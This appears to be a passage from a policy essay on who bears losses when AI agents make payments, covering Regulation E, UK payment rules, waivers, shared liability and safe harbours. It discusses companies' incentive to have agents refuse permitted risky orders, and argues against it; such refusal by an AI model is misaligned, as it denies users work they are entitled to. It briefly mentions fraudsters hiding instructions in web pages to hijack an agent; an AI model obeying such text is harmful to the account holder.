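Suppose a user gives an agent her banking password and tells it to pay a $400 bill, but it pays $4,000. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the rules that implement it, Regulation E, limit her losses from unauthorised transfers. According to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, if she gives adequate notice, the cap is up to $500 for debit cards, and a separate law typically caps credit-card losses at $50.

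But Regulation E generally doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the password to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, this holds even when that person exceeds the authority she gave, unless she has already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If the same rule covers her agent, the bank owes her nothing, and she has to try to recover the extra $3,600 from the payee or the developer.

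It is unclear whether the rule covers her agent. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. An agent is neither, although a court might decide that she gave her password to the company operating it. That reasoning is weaker for an agent running on her own computer. It is also unclear how Regulation E applies to a hijacked agent. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief got the password by fraud, but a fraudster who hides instructions in a web page uses the password through the agent, perhaps without ever seeing it.

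The banks can't settle this by contract, because the Act bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings don't automatically override federal law. Citi's term on leaked passwords seems especially open to challenge, since the customer never gave her password to the thief. National Law Review reports that regulators have indicated the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

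Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank, and the bank must generally refund unauthorised payments. A record that someone used the right password doesn't necessarily prove consent. If the bank's terms allow only the customer to approve payments, the agent's overpayment may be unauthorised.

That doesn't guarantee a refund. Customers must take reasonable steps to keep their passwords safe, and a customer who intentionally or through gross negligence fails to do so can be liable for the whole loss. A bank could argue that handing a password to an agent is an intentional breach. The customer could answer that she trusted a reputable service that couldn't work without the password. It is also unclear whether Britain's scam reimbursement rules would help if a fraudster deceived only the agent.

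She is better off if the agent uses a licensed payment initiation service, a firm that can start payments from her account without taking it over. If such a payment is unauthorised, the bank must refund her and can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was responsible.

### Waivers, shared liability and safe harbours

A law or contract can reduce the incentive to refuse in at least three ways. The effect of each depends on whether the user regrets her own choice or the agent makes a mistake.

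| Remedy | The coin she chose loses value | The agent buys the wrong coin | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad waiver | She pays | She pays | The company has little reason to warn her or improve the agent |
| Liability shared by cause | She pays, unless the agent misled her | The developer pays | Disputes about who caused the loss |
| Safe harbour for warning and complying | She pays if the warning was adequate | The developer pays | Unnecessary warnings |

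A waiver in which the user agrees not to hold the company responsible removes the company's reason to refuse. It also respects her choice if she knowingly accepts the risk that the coin will lose value. But the banks' terms also make her responsible for errors she can't foresee or prevent. Her consent is weak too, since Wells Fargo treats continued use of its services as acceptance. National Law Review advises banks to display such terms prominently, ideally in the app when a customer is about to enable an agent. A fairer waiver would cover losses in the value of the coin she chose but leave the developer responsible if the agent bought a different one.

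Shared liability works better if it divides losses by cause instead of splitting every loss by a fixed percentage. Under a fixed split, if the company in the payoff table had to repay only 10% of the loss from mistaken orders, it would still lose an average of $30 per order and refuse them all. Placing them would be worthwhile only if its share were below 4%. When losses are divided by cause, the user bears the risks she chose, the developer pays when its agent misreads an order, and the bank pays if it ignores a cancelled permission. The company then has no reason to refuse a risky order that it can carry out correctly.

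Some companies are moving in this direction. Cybernews reports that Meta offers Muse users free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and other problems with purchases. That would cover most shopping mistakes, but only a small part of a $40,000 one. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, Bank of America is working on rules for who pays when an AI-authorised payment goes wrong, and its chief executive wants a human to authorise money leaving an account. Any such system needs records that the agent can't alter, because the user and the developer will often disagree about the user's instructions.

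A safe harbour would protect the company from liability for the user's own choice if its agent warned her and then complied. FINRA already protects brokers that hold a suspicious transaction, and this safe harbour would similarly protect companies that let an informed customer go ahead. In the example, a company that warned and complied would earn an average of $19.70 per order, while one that refused would earn nothing.

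Protection from liability should require the agent to name the specific risk before taking any step it can't undo, wait for a clear answer, and then carry out the order exactly. The protection shouldn't apply if the agent ignored evidence of fraud or incapacity. It also shouldn't require a warning when the agent had nothing useful to add, or companies would attach one to every order.

A harder problem is that a company would earn slightly more from a vague warning than from a good one, since fewer users would withdraw their orders. A court or regulator would therefore have to judge the warning by the information it gave about the order, not by whether the user clicked "yes". Some users will still misread a good warning and lose money, and they would have no claim under the safe harbour. Its defenders can reply that if companies had to compensate these users, the companies would refuse the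 same order from everyone who understood it.
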